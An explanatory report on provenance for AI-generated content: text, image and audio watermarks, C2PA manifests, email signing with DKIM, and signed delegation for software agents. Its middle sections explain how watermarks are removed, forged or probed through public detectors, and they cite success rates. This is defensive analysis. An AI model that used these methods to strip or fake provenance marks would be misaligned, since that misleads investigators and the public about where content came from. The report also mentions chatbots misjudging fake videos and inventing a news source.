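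In Google DeepMind's test on live Gemini traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ statistically significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses, according to Anthropic.

With Gumbel-max sampling, the key and the preceding text completely determine the next token, so users always get the same response to the same prompt. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains how OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, avoids this. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and gives them several sets of scores, one of which applies to the current token. The software favours blocks with high scores, but only up to a set fraction of the model's uncertainty about the next token, and leaves the rest of the choice to chance. Tokens within a block keep their relative probabilities, and the model's probabilities don't change when averaged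 over the key's random numbers. The detector looks up the score of each token's block and adds the scores in the same way as for Gumbel-max.

### Images and audio

Most image and audio watermarks use one program, the encoder, to make small changes to the pixels or sound, and another, the decoder, to look for those changes. The information the encoder writes is called the payload. It may be only a marker showing that a certain company's tools made the file, or an identifier that leads to a database record, such as a stored C2PA manifest.

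A simplified encoder shows why these marks can survive damage. Suppose a secret key assigns a plus to half of the 250,000 pixels in a photograph and a minus to the other half. The encoder brightens every plus pixel by one level on a scale of 256 and darkens every minus pixel by one level, which nobody will notice. The decoder subtracts the total brightness of the minus pixels from that of the plus pixels and divides by 250,000. The result is close to 1 for a marked photograph and close to 0 for an unmarked one. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the unmarked result has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the marked result is about ten standard deviations higher.

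If someone crops the photograph to 10,000 pixels, the standard deviation rises to 0.5 and the mark stands out by only two standard deviations, even if the decoder can identify which part of the pattern remains. Changing each pixel by three levels instead of one would raise that margin to six standard deviations, but viewers might see grain in a clear sky. Stronger marks survive more damage but are easier to see or hear.

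In newer systems, the encoder and decoder are often neural networks. Developers train the two together, and compress, resize or crop the encoded image before it reaches the decoder. The training penalises both visible changes to the image and errors in the recovered payload, and developers choose the weight of each penalty. They train audio systems the same way, using damage such as compression, background noise and re-recording through a loudspeaker.

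A longer payload also makes each bit easier to damage, because it spreads the same small change over more bits. Decoders therefore have to tolerate some errors, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a company's payload is 32 bits long, and the decoder produces random bits when it reads an unmarked image. All 32 would match by chance in about one in 4.3 billion unmarked images. If the decoder accepts up to four wrong bits, the rate rises to about one in 100,000.

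### Theoretical limits

Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that a text watermark can be undetectable to anyone without the key. Their definition requires that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even by sending many prompts and choosing each based on the earlier responses. Gumbel-max sampling fails this test because anyone who repeats a prompt will notice that the response never varies.

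The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The scheme's detector also works only if the text contains an unbroken passage of the model's output that was generated with enough randomness. Christ, Gunn and Zamir show that some condition of this kind is necessary.

An undetectable watermark can still be removable. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong watermark, one that nobody can remove without noticeably damaging the content, is impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a response is good. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and that a chain of such changes can lead from one good response to practically any other. After enough changes, the result no longer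 depends on the original response, so it doesn't depend on the watermark key either. A detector that flagged the result would also have to flag many unwatermarked texts. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which scheme the provider uses.

The assumption about judging quality is easy to satisfy for a short business email. It is harder to satisfy for a legal argument or a mathematical proof, where someone who needed the model's help may not notice that an edit introduced a mistake. The theorem also does not establish how much work removal takes, so a watermark might still deter people in a hurry.

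Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee calculate how much of a watermark must survive editing for any detector to find it. They assume that a text has *n* tokens and that a fraction *n*^(−p) of them still carry the mark after editing. They also assume that the language model's uncertainty, meaning the total probability it gives to all tokens except the most likely one, is about *n*^(−q). For very long texts, the textGrain watermark is detectable if p + q is less than 1/2, and the Gumbel-max watermark if 2p + q is less than 1.

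For example, if a text has 10,000 tokens and the model typically gave its most likely token a probability of 90%, q is 1/4. Detection then requires about 320 marked tokens to survive editing with Gumbel-max, and about 1,000 with textGrain. The formulas describe a limit and ignore constant factors, so the real numbers could be quite different, but they imply that textGrain tolerates less editing than Gumbel-max when text is predictable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute this to textGrain's fixed number of columns. They construct a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not.

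### Removing a watermark

Rewording a text is the obvious way to remove its mark. How well this works depends mainly on what the scheme combines with its key. If the lists depend on the four preceding tokens, a token keeps its mark only if it and those four are unchanged. Changing 10% of the tokens at random therefore leaves about 59% of the marks, and changing 25% leaves about 24%.

By OpenAI's own figures, textGrain's detection rate also falls steeply when text is edited. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the rate from 92% to 66%, and editing a quarter of the words cut it to 17%. The detector did better on longer passages, finding the mark in about 80% of those with 200 tokens and about 95% of those with 400.

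Carmona and colleagues applied a range of edits, including automatic paraphrasing, to 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts and measured how much of each detector's advantage over guessing disappeared. Under the most damaging edit, SynthID-Text lost about two-thirds of its advantage. A green-list scheme that uses several preceding tokens lost 80% or 93%, depending on the model. Unigram, which uses one fixed green list, lost only 15% to 18%. Two schemes that mark whole sentences according to their meaning lost all of their advantage after a trivial edit.

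Removing a watermark is less useful to an attacker if it also makes the text worse. *MarkSec* (2026) tested five removal methods on SynthID-Text with three language models. The methods removed the mark from 69% to 100% of texts, but success ranged from 22% to 87% when counting only texts that an automated judge also rated acceptable. The method with the highest raw success did worst on this second measure for all three models. Still, an attacker who chose the best method for each model would have succeeded 76% to 87% of the time, so it seems realistic to assume that attackers can remove a mark from ordinary prose and keep its quality.

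Both tests used smaller models than those companies sell. Carmona and colleagues also had to use SynthID-Text as Google released it, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public. The percentages may therefore differ for Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but a full rewrite will.

### Forging a watermark

Spoofing is the opposite attack, in which someone makes a text carry the mark of a model that did not write it. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that this is practical. The researchers had no access to the key, but they collected text from a marked model and inferred enough of the green lists to write new text that the detector would accept. They could use the same knowledge to remove marks. They put the cost at under $50 and the average success rate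 at more than 80%.

That attack works because lists repeat. If the list depends on one preceding word, every occurrence of "the" reveals a little more about which words are green after "the". If it depends on several words, most combinations appear too rarely for an attacker to learn anything. When Carmona and colleagues ran the 2024 attack against newer schemes as well, with 5,000 to 12,000 marked texts, it succeeded at least 98% of the time against Unigram and at least 90% against the one-word green list. Against SynthID-Text it succeeded 6% to 9% of the time, compared with the 5% of unmarked text that the detector was set to accept.

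Designers therefore face a conflict. Changing the list every few words makes it harder to learn than a list that rarely changes, but also makes the watermark easier to erase by paraphrasing. Carmona and colleagues tried to find a compromise with KeyedLex, which chooses among four lists according to the grammar of the previous sentence. Its detector tries all four lists on each sentence, so it can find the watermark even if someone has reworded the previous sentence. Forgers still succeeded 33% of the time on one model and 56% on the other, and the most damaging edits erased 53% and 60% of the signal. Carmona and colleagues rank KeyedLex first because they score each watermark by the worse of its two results. But the share of forgeries accepted and the share of signal lost are different measures, and a provider more worried about forgery would still choose SynthID-Text.

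How well SynthID-Text resists forgery is less certain than those figures suggest. *DITTO* (2025) describes an attack that trains another model on marked text, and reports that it was highly effective against both SynthID-Text and green-list watermarks. Carmona and colleagues also trained a model on 10,000 examples of marked text, but the detector accepted only 5% to 9% of its output. The *DITTO* attack has an adjustable strength setting, which may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have run both attacks against the same version of the watermark.

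Forgery is also getting easier in some cases. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports that a small model with 4 billion parameters learned to forge one watermark 62% of the time from 100 pairs of training texts. An earlier method trained on 10,000 examples succeeded 6% of the time. The attacker did not need access to the detector or any details of the watermarking scheme.

A forger may be able to exploit a genuine watermark without learning how it works. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes piggyback spoofing, in which someone changes a few words of a genuinely watermarked text to reverse its meaning or add something harmful. Suppose the firm's purchasing assistant writes a watermarked email of 200 tokens, and someone changes the account number from 4417 to 9902. Nearly all the other tokens keep their marks, so the detector still attributes the email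 to the model. A digital signature on the email would no longer verify after the change. The robustness that protects a watermark against removal also helps this kind of forger, and a secret key can't prevent it.

Forgery damages attribution more than removal does, because it weakens every positive result. Suppose a detector finds the mark in 90% of a model's texts and, by chance, in 1% of other texts. A detection is then 90 times as likely for a text from the model as for another text. If people edit the model's texts and the detection rate falls to 30%, a detection is still 30 times as likely for a text from the model. If nobody removes marks but forgers add them to 5% of the other texts, the ratio falls from 90 to about 15. If they add them to 20%, it falls to about 4.

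Removing a watermark also leaves the text looking like most other text, which has no mark, so a sensible investigator would conclude little from its absence. A forged mark points to a specific company or to the people who use its model, and they may have no way to disprove the link except with the provider's records. Once forgeries are known to exist, someone who did use the model can claim that the mark in their text is forged too.

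### What companies have deployed

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the method had been ready for about a year while the company debated releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content.

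In May 2026, OpenAI started adding Google's SynthID watermark to images alongside C2PA manifests, as its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. The manifest holds more information, and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July and announced text marking for the EU in October. Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August. Google offers SynthID for images, audio, text and video, and has published the text version as open-source code. According to the think tank CEPA, Google also uses SynthID on text from Gemini.

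The text marks are much less open to outside checks than the marks on images and audio:

| Provider and content | Watermark | Where it applies | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, text | SynthID-Text | Gemini | Whoever holds Google's key; developers can use the open-source code with keys of their own |
| OpenAI, images | SynthID | ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Anyone, through a public web page or an API |
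| OpenAI, audio | SynthID | Supported audio from OpenAI's tools | Anyone, through the same page or API |
| OpenAI, text | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; optional for API customers elsewhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Anthropic, text | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide | Eligible organisations such as regulators, police, media and researchers, plus some businesses |

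The text watermarks don't identify users. Anthropic says neither its mark nor its key contains anything about the person, organisation or conversation. OpenAI's text detector does not identify the user or reveal the prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. For images, OpenAI says only that the SynthID signal indicates whether its tools encoded the image. A text mark in a fraudulent email would probably lead investigators to the right provider, but they would still need its account records to identify the sender.

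A genuine mark also doesn't show that the model wrote the text. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A firm therefore can't use the mark to decide which invoice emails to trust, since an honest supplier's email will be marked if Claude translated it and a fraudster's will be unmarked if typed by hand.

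A missing mark does not show that a person wrote the text. Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from ChatGPT. Developers can also weaken the mark unintentionally. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose output may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the default sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are.

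OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs but does not list plain text. The company cited the weaknesses of text detection as one reason for limiting access to its text detector, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. There is also a security argument for restricting access, since people could use an open detector to test each draft until they had removed or forged a mark.

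This restriction makes outsiders depend on the company whose model is in question. *DHMark* (2026) argues that a journalist, university or court should be able to check a watermark without learning the secret key or sending the text back to the provider. It proposes a public-key watermark, which lets people check a mark without being able to make one, much as digital signatures do. It also describes an alternative, PVMark, in which the provider keeps its key secret but publishes a cryptographic proof that it ran the detector correctly.

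## Checking a received file and reporting the result

Someone who receives a picture may find a manifest, a watermark, both or neither. Young and colleagues propose an order to check for these signals and recommend which results to show the public. Their procedure covers images, audio and video, but leaves out text because its marks are less reliable.

### Manifest first, then watermark, then fingerprint

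Suppose the supplier sends the firm its AI-generated picture of a warehouse. The company that runs the image generator signed the picture on its own servers and added a watermark. It also stored a copy of the manifest with the watermark's identifier and a fingerprint of the picture, either of which can be used to find that copy. A fingerprint is a compact hash of the picture's general appearance, so it usually still matches after the picture is compressed or resized.

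The validator first checks the manifest in the file. If the signature is valid and comes from a trusted signer, and the hard binding matches the picture, the check ends. Otherwise the validator looks for a watermark, uses its identifier to fetch the stored manifest, and compares the hash in that manifest with the file. If this fails too, it searches the database for a matching fingerprint.

A person has to review any fingerprint match, since two different pictures can share a fingerprint and an edited picture can keep its old one. If someone changes 4417 to 9902 in a scanned invoice, so few pixels change that the fingerprint may stay the same. Young and colleagues therefore reserve fingerprints for manual forensic work.

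The manifest check has three possible outcomes: the manifest matches the file, doesn't match it, or is missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, because a detector may be unavailable, for example, or a watermark may lead to a manifest that is no longer in the store. That makes 75 combinations on paper. Young and colleagues list 60 of them and give each a confidence level:

| Manifest in the file | Combinations | High | Low | Lowest | Cannot be asserted |
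|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not match | 22 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

High confidence means that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements since. If the file contains a matching manifest, confidence is high whatever the other checks return, which accounts for 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file. In two of those four, the file also contains a manifest that doesn't match, probably because someone replaced the original.

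A third of the combinations give high confidence, but far fewer than a third of files will. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield nothing until more software attaches manifests. The watermark is also of limited help, because the stored hash matches only if the picture's data are exactly as the signer left them. It can help with a picture whose manifest someone deleted, but the hash will not match a screenshot or a recompressed copy.

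Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and that forensic investigators get access to the rest. A tool that followed this rule would show nothing for a screenshot of an AI-generated image, even if the watermark were intact. OpenAI's public checker looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks and reports whichever it finds. Reporting either one identifies more AI-generated images, but a watermark without its manifest gives the viewer little context, and an attacker can exploit that.

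### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. For example, someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of a protest could use an AI editor to erase a piece of litter from the pavement. The editor correctly signs a manifest stating that an AI tool changed part of the picture, and it adds a watermark. A validator that reads only the watermark may then label the whole photograph as AI-generated or modified, even though the manifest and watermark are both genuine.

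The remedy is for the validator to display a thumbnail of the original and highlight the edited region, so that viewers can see that only the litter was removed. This works only if the editing software recorded both and the platform kept the manifest. Young and colleagues therefore want platforms to let users download the complete manifest, even when a feed has no room to display it.

An attacker can pass off a synthetic image as a photograph by removing its manifest and watermark and signing it again with a certificate stolen from somebody's device. The attacker writes in the new manifest that a camera captured the image, so reporting more detail from the manifest doesn't help. The validator needs an up-to-date list of trusted signers so that it can withhold the result or show a warning once someone has reported the theft.

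Until then, even a validator that follows the whole procedure will display the false claim. Young and colleagues suggest also considering the security level in the signing certificate, since the owner of an ordinary computer can replace or modify the signing program. A low level would warn viewers to trust the manifest less. But the security level would not reveal that a key had been stolen from a highly rated device, and validators that skip revocation checks, as some do by default, would also miss a reported theft.

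An attacker can also change the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata to present an old disaster as a current one. A validator defeats this attack by ignoring unsigned metadata. Young and colleagues warn that laws requiring platforms to show any provenance data in a widely adopted format could instead show manipulated dates to more people.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A validator that stops once the manifest matches never checks the watermark. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) show what such a validator can miss. They generated 500 images with the AI model Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, an invisible watermark from Meta. They then made two signed versions of each image. One had a manifest that disclosed the AI model. The other had a manifest that recorded only an edit by a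 photo editor and omitted the field for AI origin.

Both signatures passed verification. When the researchers submitted both versions of one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator, it displayed the honest version as AI-generated and the misleading version as human-edited. The validator could not read the watermark, which was the same in both.

Nemecek and colleagues propose a cross-check that reads both signals on every file. If the manifest is valid and doesn't disclose AI generation, but the detector finds an AI watermark, the software flags a contradiction. They tested it on 3,500 images in seven groups of 500:

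- images with no watermark or manifest
- images with only a watermark
- watermarked images with the honest manifest
- watermarked images with the misleading manifest
- three more groups with the misleading manifest, which the researchers had first compressed, cropped by 10%, or put through a simulated screenshot

The cross-check classified every image correctly. The images were easy to separate because the detector recovered at least 90% of the watermark's 256 bits from every marked image and about 50% on average from unmarked ones, with the threshold at 75%. A weaker watermark might not survive the same edits, leaving the misleading manifest as the only signal. Because all the images were AI-generated, the experiment did not measure how often the cross-check would wrongly flag a real photograph.

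The researchers signed the manifests with a homemade certificate, and Content Credentials Verify warned that it did not recognise the issuer. Young and colleagues' procedure would have rejected these files for the same reason. Nemecek and colleagues argue that someone could open a watermarked AI image in Photoshop, edit it lightly, and export it with a trusted signature and the same contradiction. This seems plausible, but they did not test it.

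A contradiction between the signals also doesn't show which one is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues call such a file an "authenticated fake", but a forger could produce the same results by adding an AI watermark to a genuine photograph and then having an editing program sign it. A validator should therefore report both findings and refer the file to a person. Young and colleagues' table, which they call illustrative, has no row for a file whose manifest matches but whose watermark leads to a manifest that doesn't.

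The cross-check requires access to a detector for every watermark the file might carry. As an alternative, Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA require signing software to look for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. An editing program that followed this rule would catch the omission, but an attacker who controlled the signing software could skip the check.

### What positive and missing results mean

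The reliability of a positive result from a watermark detector depends on the detector's error rates and on the proportion of checked files that are AI-made.

Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 files, of which 500 (5%) are AI-made. A detector that finds 90% of them flags 450. If it also flags 1% of the other 9,500 files, it adds 95 false alarms, so 450 of its 545 positives, or 83%, are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would raise about one false alarm, and 99.8% of its positives would be correct. But if only 0.5% of the files were AI-made, the same detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct for only 31% of its positives.

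Confirming a low false-positive rate by testing takes many files. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 unmarked files, that result alone rules out only rates above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 unmarked files with no false alarms.

Detection rates can also be well below 90%. For its text watermark, OpenAI reports rates from 42% in Romanian to 69% in Spanish at a 1% false-positive rate, before it strengthens the mark in the weaker languages. At the Romanian rate, about three in ten of the newsroom's positives would be wrong.

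A missing signal is harder to interpret. With the 90% detector and a 1% false-positive rate, 9,455 of the newsroom's files would go unflagged, and 50 of them, or 0.5%, would be AI-made, compared with 5% of all the files. But if half of the AI-made files came from tools that add no watermark, the detector would find only 225 of them, and 2.8% of the unflagged files would be AI-made. A fraudster can deliberately choose such a tool, so a negative result is least reliable when somebody has a reason to deceive.

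OpenAI says a signal may be missing for innocent reasons, such as the file predating the company's marking, coming from an unsupported product, or losing its metadata in an upload, or an audio clip being too short. When its checker finds neither metadata nor a watermark in an image, OpenAI says it draws no definitive conclusion about whether its tools made the image. Someone who gets this result can accurately report "no OpenAI signal found," but not "not AI-generated."

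Young and colleagues expect people to become more suspicious of content without a manifest as signed content becomes common. That suspicion could discredit people who film human rights abuses without a signing camera. Young and colleagues suggest validators may then need to state explicitly that provenance cannot be asserted, and people may have to judge such footage by other evidence.

### What platforms keep and show

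Most people see pictures on social media and never open a validator, so they depend on what the platform keeps and displays. The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI-generated video to eight platforms, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. All eight removed the marker. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and only in the description, where viewers had to look for it.

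Indicator, an online publication, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms for an audit published in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit.

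Some of the failures occur because platforms read one company's metadata and ignore another's. *AI disclosure on social media*, an account of the March audit by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Pinterest recognised the C2PA metadata in OpenAI's images but not in Google's. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, which uses a different metadata field, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Nobody in these tests tried to hide the origin of the files, so the labelling rate for deliberate fakes is probably lower.

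Platforms also differ in how they display provenance. In examples from Young and colleagues, LinkedIn added a Content Credentials icon automatically, while the labels on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube depended on what the uploader declared.

Much less is known about how readers interpret such labels. Young and colleagues did not test their proposed displays on readers. They call for studies of how people understand provenance information and how they respond when only some of the content they see carries it. They based their advice to show thumbnails and edited regions on an analysis of attacks, and many viewers might still notice only the letters "AI".

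A chatbot is not a reliable substitute for a validator. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the company NewsGuard showed chatbots fake videos made with OpenAI's Sora. Even when the visible Sora watermark was intact, Grok failed to identify 30% of the videos as AI-generated and ChatGPT failed on 7.5%, while Gemini identified them all. Grok attributed one video to "Sora News", a news organisation that doesn't exist.

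### Public detectors and attackers

Public detectors are still often missing or unreliable, although California and the EU began requiring them on August 2, 2026. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a review of 13 companies that month by the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that identified every image from its own AI tool.

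Ordinary edits cause some of the misses. Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 images from Meta's own generator, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Image Detector Fails To Identify Some Of Its Own*. It verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that Google's detector missed a Google AI image that had been photographed on a screen.

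A public detector can also help an attacker. In an oracle attack, someone submits many slightly altered copies of a file and learns from the results. If the detector returns a confidence score and blurring part of the sky lowers it from 0.98 to 0.95, the attacker keeps the blur and tries other small changes until the score falls below the threshold. A forger can instead start with an unmarked picture and keep each change that raises its score.

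Withholding the score slows this down, because most small changes don't alter a yes-or-no answer. The attacker can still damage the picture until the detector answers "no", and then undo as much of the damage as possible without bringing back the "yes". Query limits slow the search further. At 100 queries a day per account, a search that needs 10,000 queries would take 100 days with one account, but only one day with 100 accounts. For tools that recognise AI content without a watermark, Young and colleagues therefore recommend both limiting queries and restricting access to known partners. Such tools can also be trained on past attacks. In the Microsoft team's experiments, training a detector on manipulated images cut the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2%.

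Young and colleagues recommend that a company use several watermarks or unique keys before it opens its watermark detector to the public. For example, the company could embed two watermarks and let the public check only one. An attacker who erased the public mark could not tell whether the private one had survived. If the company used separate keys for different groups of files, what an attacker learned from one group would be less useful against another. Manifest validators don't need this protection because they use only the signer's public key.

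These measures do little against simple removal. Anyone can crop a picture without consulting a detector, and would need only one query to confirm that the mark was gone. The restrictions also affect honest users, as OpenAI excludes commercial fraud prevention from its programme for higher query limits. The firm in the invoice example could check the supplier's pictures within the default limits, but could not check the accompanying email without access to the text detector.

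## Proving who sent a message

To find out who sent the supplier's email, the firm has to rely on email authentication, because a watermark could at most link the text to an AI model. The main method is DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), in which the sender's mail server signs each outgoing message on behalf of its domain (the part of an address after the @ sign).

### What a DKIM signature covers

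Suppose billing@supplier.example emails the invoice payable to the account ending in 4417. The supplier's server hashes the message body, including attachments, and writes the hash into a new header field, along with the signing domain and a list of the other header fields it will sign, such as From, To, Subject and Date. It then signs the new field and the listed fields with the domain's private key. The firm's server fetches the public key from the supplier's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, so DKIM needs no certificate authority.

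If someone swaps the attachment in transit for one that gives 9902, the body no longer matches its hash and the check fails. If the email only links to an invoice on a website, the signature covers the link but not the invoice.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) says that a domain's owner uses a signature to claim "some responsibility" for a message. It distinguishes the signer from the author and says DKIM is not meant as strong proof of authorship or contents. A valid signature therefore shows that the signed parts haven't changed since a server with the domain's key signed them, but not which employee wrote the email or whether account 4417 is the right one.

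An attacker can alter some signed emails without invalidating the signature. DKIM lets a signer hash only the first part of the body so that a mailing list can add a footer, but an attacker can then add text that hides the original on the reader's screen. Crocker and colleagues warn signers to be extremely wary of this option. An attacker can also add a second From line, and some email programs display only one of the two. The signer can prevent this by listing From twice among the signed fields, which makes the check fail if someone adds a second one.

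DKIM also doesn't require the signing domain to match the address in the From line. A fraudster could sign as fraudster.example and put the supplier's address in that line. A companion standard called DMARC deals with this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, edited by Herr and Levine, in May 2026. A message passes if its DKIM domain matches the From domain, or if a separate check of the sending server, called SPF, succeeds for a matching domain. Lookalike domains still get through, as the email security company Suped notes in its guide *RFC 9989 explained*. A fraudster who registers supp1ier.example can sign for it and pass every check.

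### A hijacked mailbox

If a thief logs in to the billing clerk's mailbox and sends an invoice payable to 9902, the supplier's server signs it like any other email. DKIM and DMARC both pass, and both results are correct. Crocker and colleagues recommend that the outgoing server authenticate whoever submits a message, possibly scan the content, and limit how much each user can send. A thief with the clerk's password gets past the login, and a single well-written invoice is unlikely to trigger the other controls.

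The signature still helps an investigator. It shows that the invoice came through the supplier's mail system or from someone who had its key.

This evidence can disappear, because Crocker and colleagues did not design DKIM for archived mail. Once the supplier replaces its key and removes the old one from the DNS, nobody can fetch it to repeat the check. The firm should therefore save the public key and the result of the check with the original message. A court would still have to accept that the firm saved the right key, but that is easier to corroborate than the origin of an email with no usable signature.

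Some billing systems use a shared-key code instead of a signature when they notify a customer's software about an invoice. Either method lets the customer detect a change made in transit, but only a signature would help the customer in court if the supplier later denied sending the notice. Shared keys also work badly in groups, because if three agents use the same key, each can impersonate either of the others.

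### Replayed messages

A signature remains valid when someone resends the message. If the firm's assistant sends the firm's bank a signed instruction to pay the supplier 18,400 euros, a dishonest supplier with a copy could submit it again. Spammers use a similar method with email, getting a reputable provider to sign one message and then resending it to large numbers of people. *New Authentication Protocol DKIM2* (2024) reports that such attacks have increased since late 2021 and caused serious trouble for large mailbox operators.

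The usual defence is to put a nonce (a value used only once), an expiry time and the intended recipient inside the signed message. Suppose the payment instruction contains the nonce 7f21, expires at 12:05 and names the firm's bank. The bank stores 7f21 until 12:05 and rejects any second copy. After that it can delete the nonce, because it will reject every copy as expired. Another bank would have no record of 7f21, but would reject the instruction because it names a different recipient. Someone who holds back the original can still deliver it late, provided it arrives before 12:05.

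DKIM lacks most of this protection. Its signature can cover the visible To line, but mail servers deliver messages using a separate envelope address that the signature does not cover. The signature can include an expiry time, though Crocker and colleagues say they did not intend this as a defence against replay.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that each server sign the envelope's sender and recipient before passing a message on. The receiving server compares these with the addresses actually used. Anyone who replays a message to new recipients then has to sign as an intermediary. Large mailbox providers can count the copies that arrive through that intermediary, but this wouldn't reveal an invoice replayed only once.

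DKIM2 would also make it easier to trace an alteration. An intermediary that changes a message has to record how to undo the change, then sign the new version. If a mail gateway changes 4417 to 9902 and follows the rules, the firm's server can reconstruct the original, verify the supplier's signature on it, and identify the gateway as the source of the change. An intermediary may instead declare that the earlier body can't be reconstructed, in which case the firm has to decide whether to trust that intermediary. The IETF's *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), a separate draft, argues that signing the envelope addresses is enough to deal with the main threats.

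DKIM2 is still a working-group draft, and major mailbox providers do not yet support it, according to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained*.

### How software agents identify themselves

An agent that orders through a supplier's website sends web requests instead of email. These agents usually identify themselves by a name, which any other program can copy. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF standardised as RFC 9421 in 2024, let the sender sign chosen parts of a request and include an expiry time and a nonce. If the signature doesn't cover a digest of the request's body, a relay can change an account number in the body and the signature will still verify.

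Web Bot Auth applies this standard to crawlers and agents. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts to the IETF's web standards group in May 2025. The agent adds a Signature-Agent header field that gives the location of its public keys. The website fetches the keys from a directory at a fixed address and checks the signature. As with DKIM, a valid signature identifies whoever controls the keys, usually the company that runs the agent, and not the customer who gave the agent its task. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another IETF draft, would let that company also publish the agent's purpose and expected request rate, but these would be the company's own claims.

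Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the early drafts, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, which also lists a target of April 2026 for submitting the specifications for approval. The work is running late. Meunier and Major (2026) were still revising their draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, in August. The working group has since replaced that draft with its own, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), one version of which is dated September.

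Agents can also deal with each other directly through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that gives its name, skills and contact addresses, and the publisher can sign the card. The signing software first puts the file into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that the same card always produces the same digest. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes development kits that can sign and verify cards.

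Signatures on agent cards are optional, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* notes, so an attacker who can alter a card can remove its signature. An impostor can also sign a false card with their own keys and include a link to those keys, so the signature will verify. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends that operators decide in advance which signers to accept and what to do when a key or card is revoked. Even a trusted card only describes the agent and doesn't show that anyone has authorised it to spend money.

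### A chain with a 500-euro limit

Suppose Anna, a buyer at the firm, wants her purchasing agent to order packaging. She signs a grant that names the agent's public key and lets the agent spend up to 500 euros with one supplier until Friday. The purchasing agent passes the job to an ordering agent and signs a second grant, which names the ordering agent's key and allows up to 200 euros with the same supplier until Wednesday. The ordering agent then signs an order for 180 euros and sends it to the supplier with both grants.

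The supplier makes these checks:

1. It verifies Anna's signature with a key that it already trusts, and confirms that the firm lets her approve such purchases.
2. It verifies the second grant with the key named in Anna's grant.
3. It confirms that the second grant is no broader than Anna's in amount, supplier or time.
4. It verifies the order with the key named in the second grant, and confirms that 180 euros is within the limit.
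5. It confirms that the order names this supplier and has a new nonce, and that neither grant has expired or been revoked.

If the ordering agent asks for 260 euros, the order fails even though Anna allowed 500. If the purchasing agent writes 800 euros into the second grant, the third check fails.

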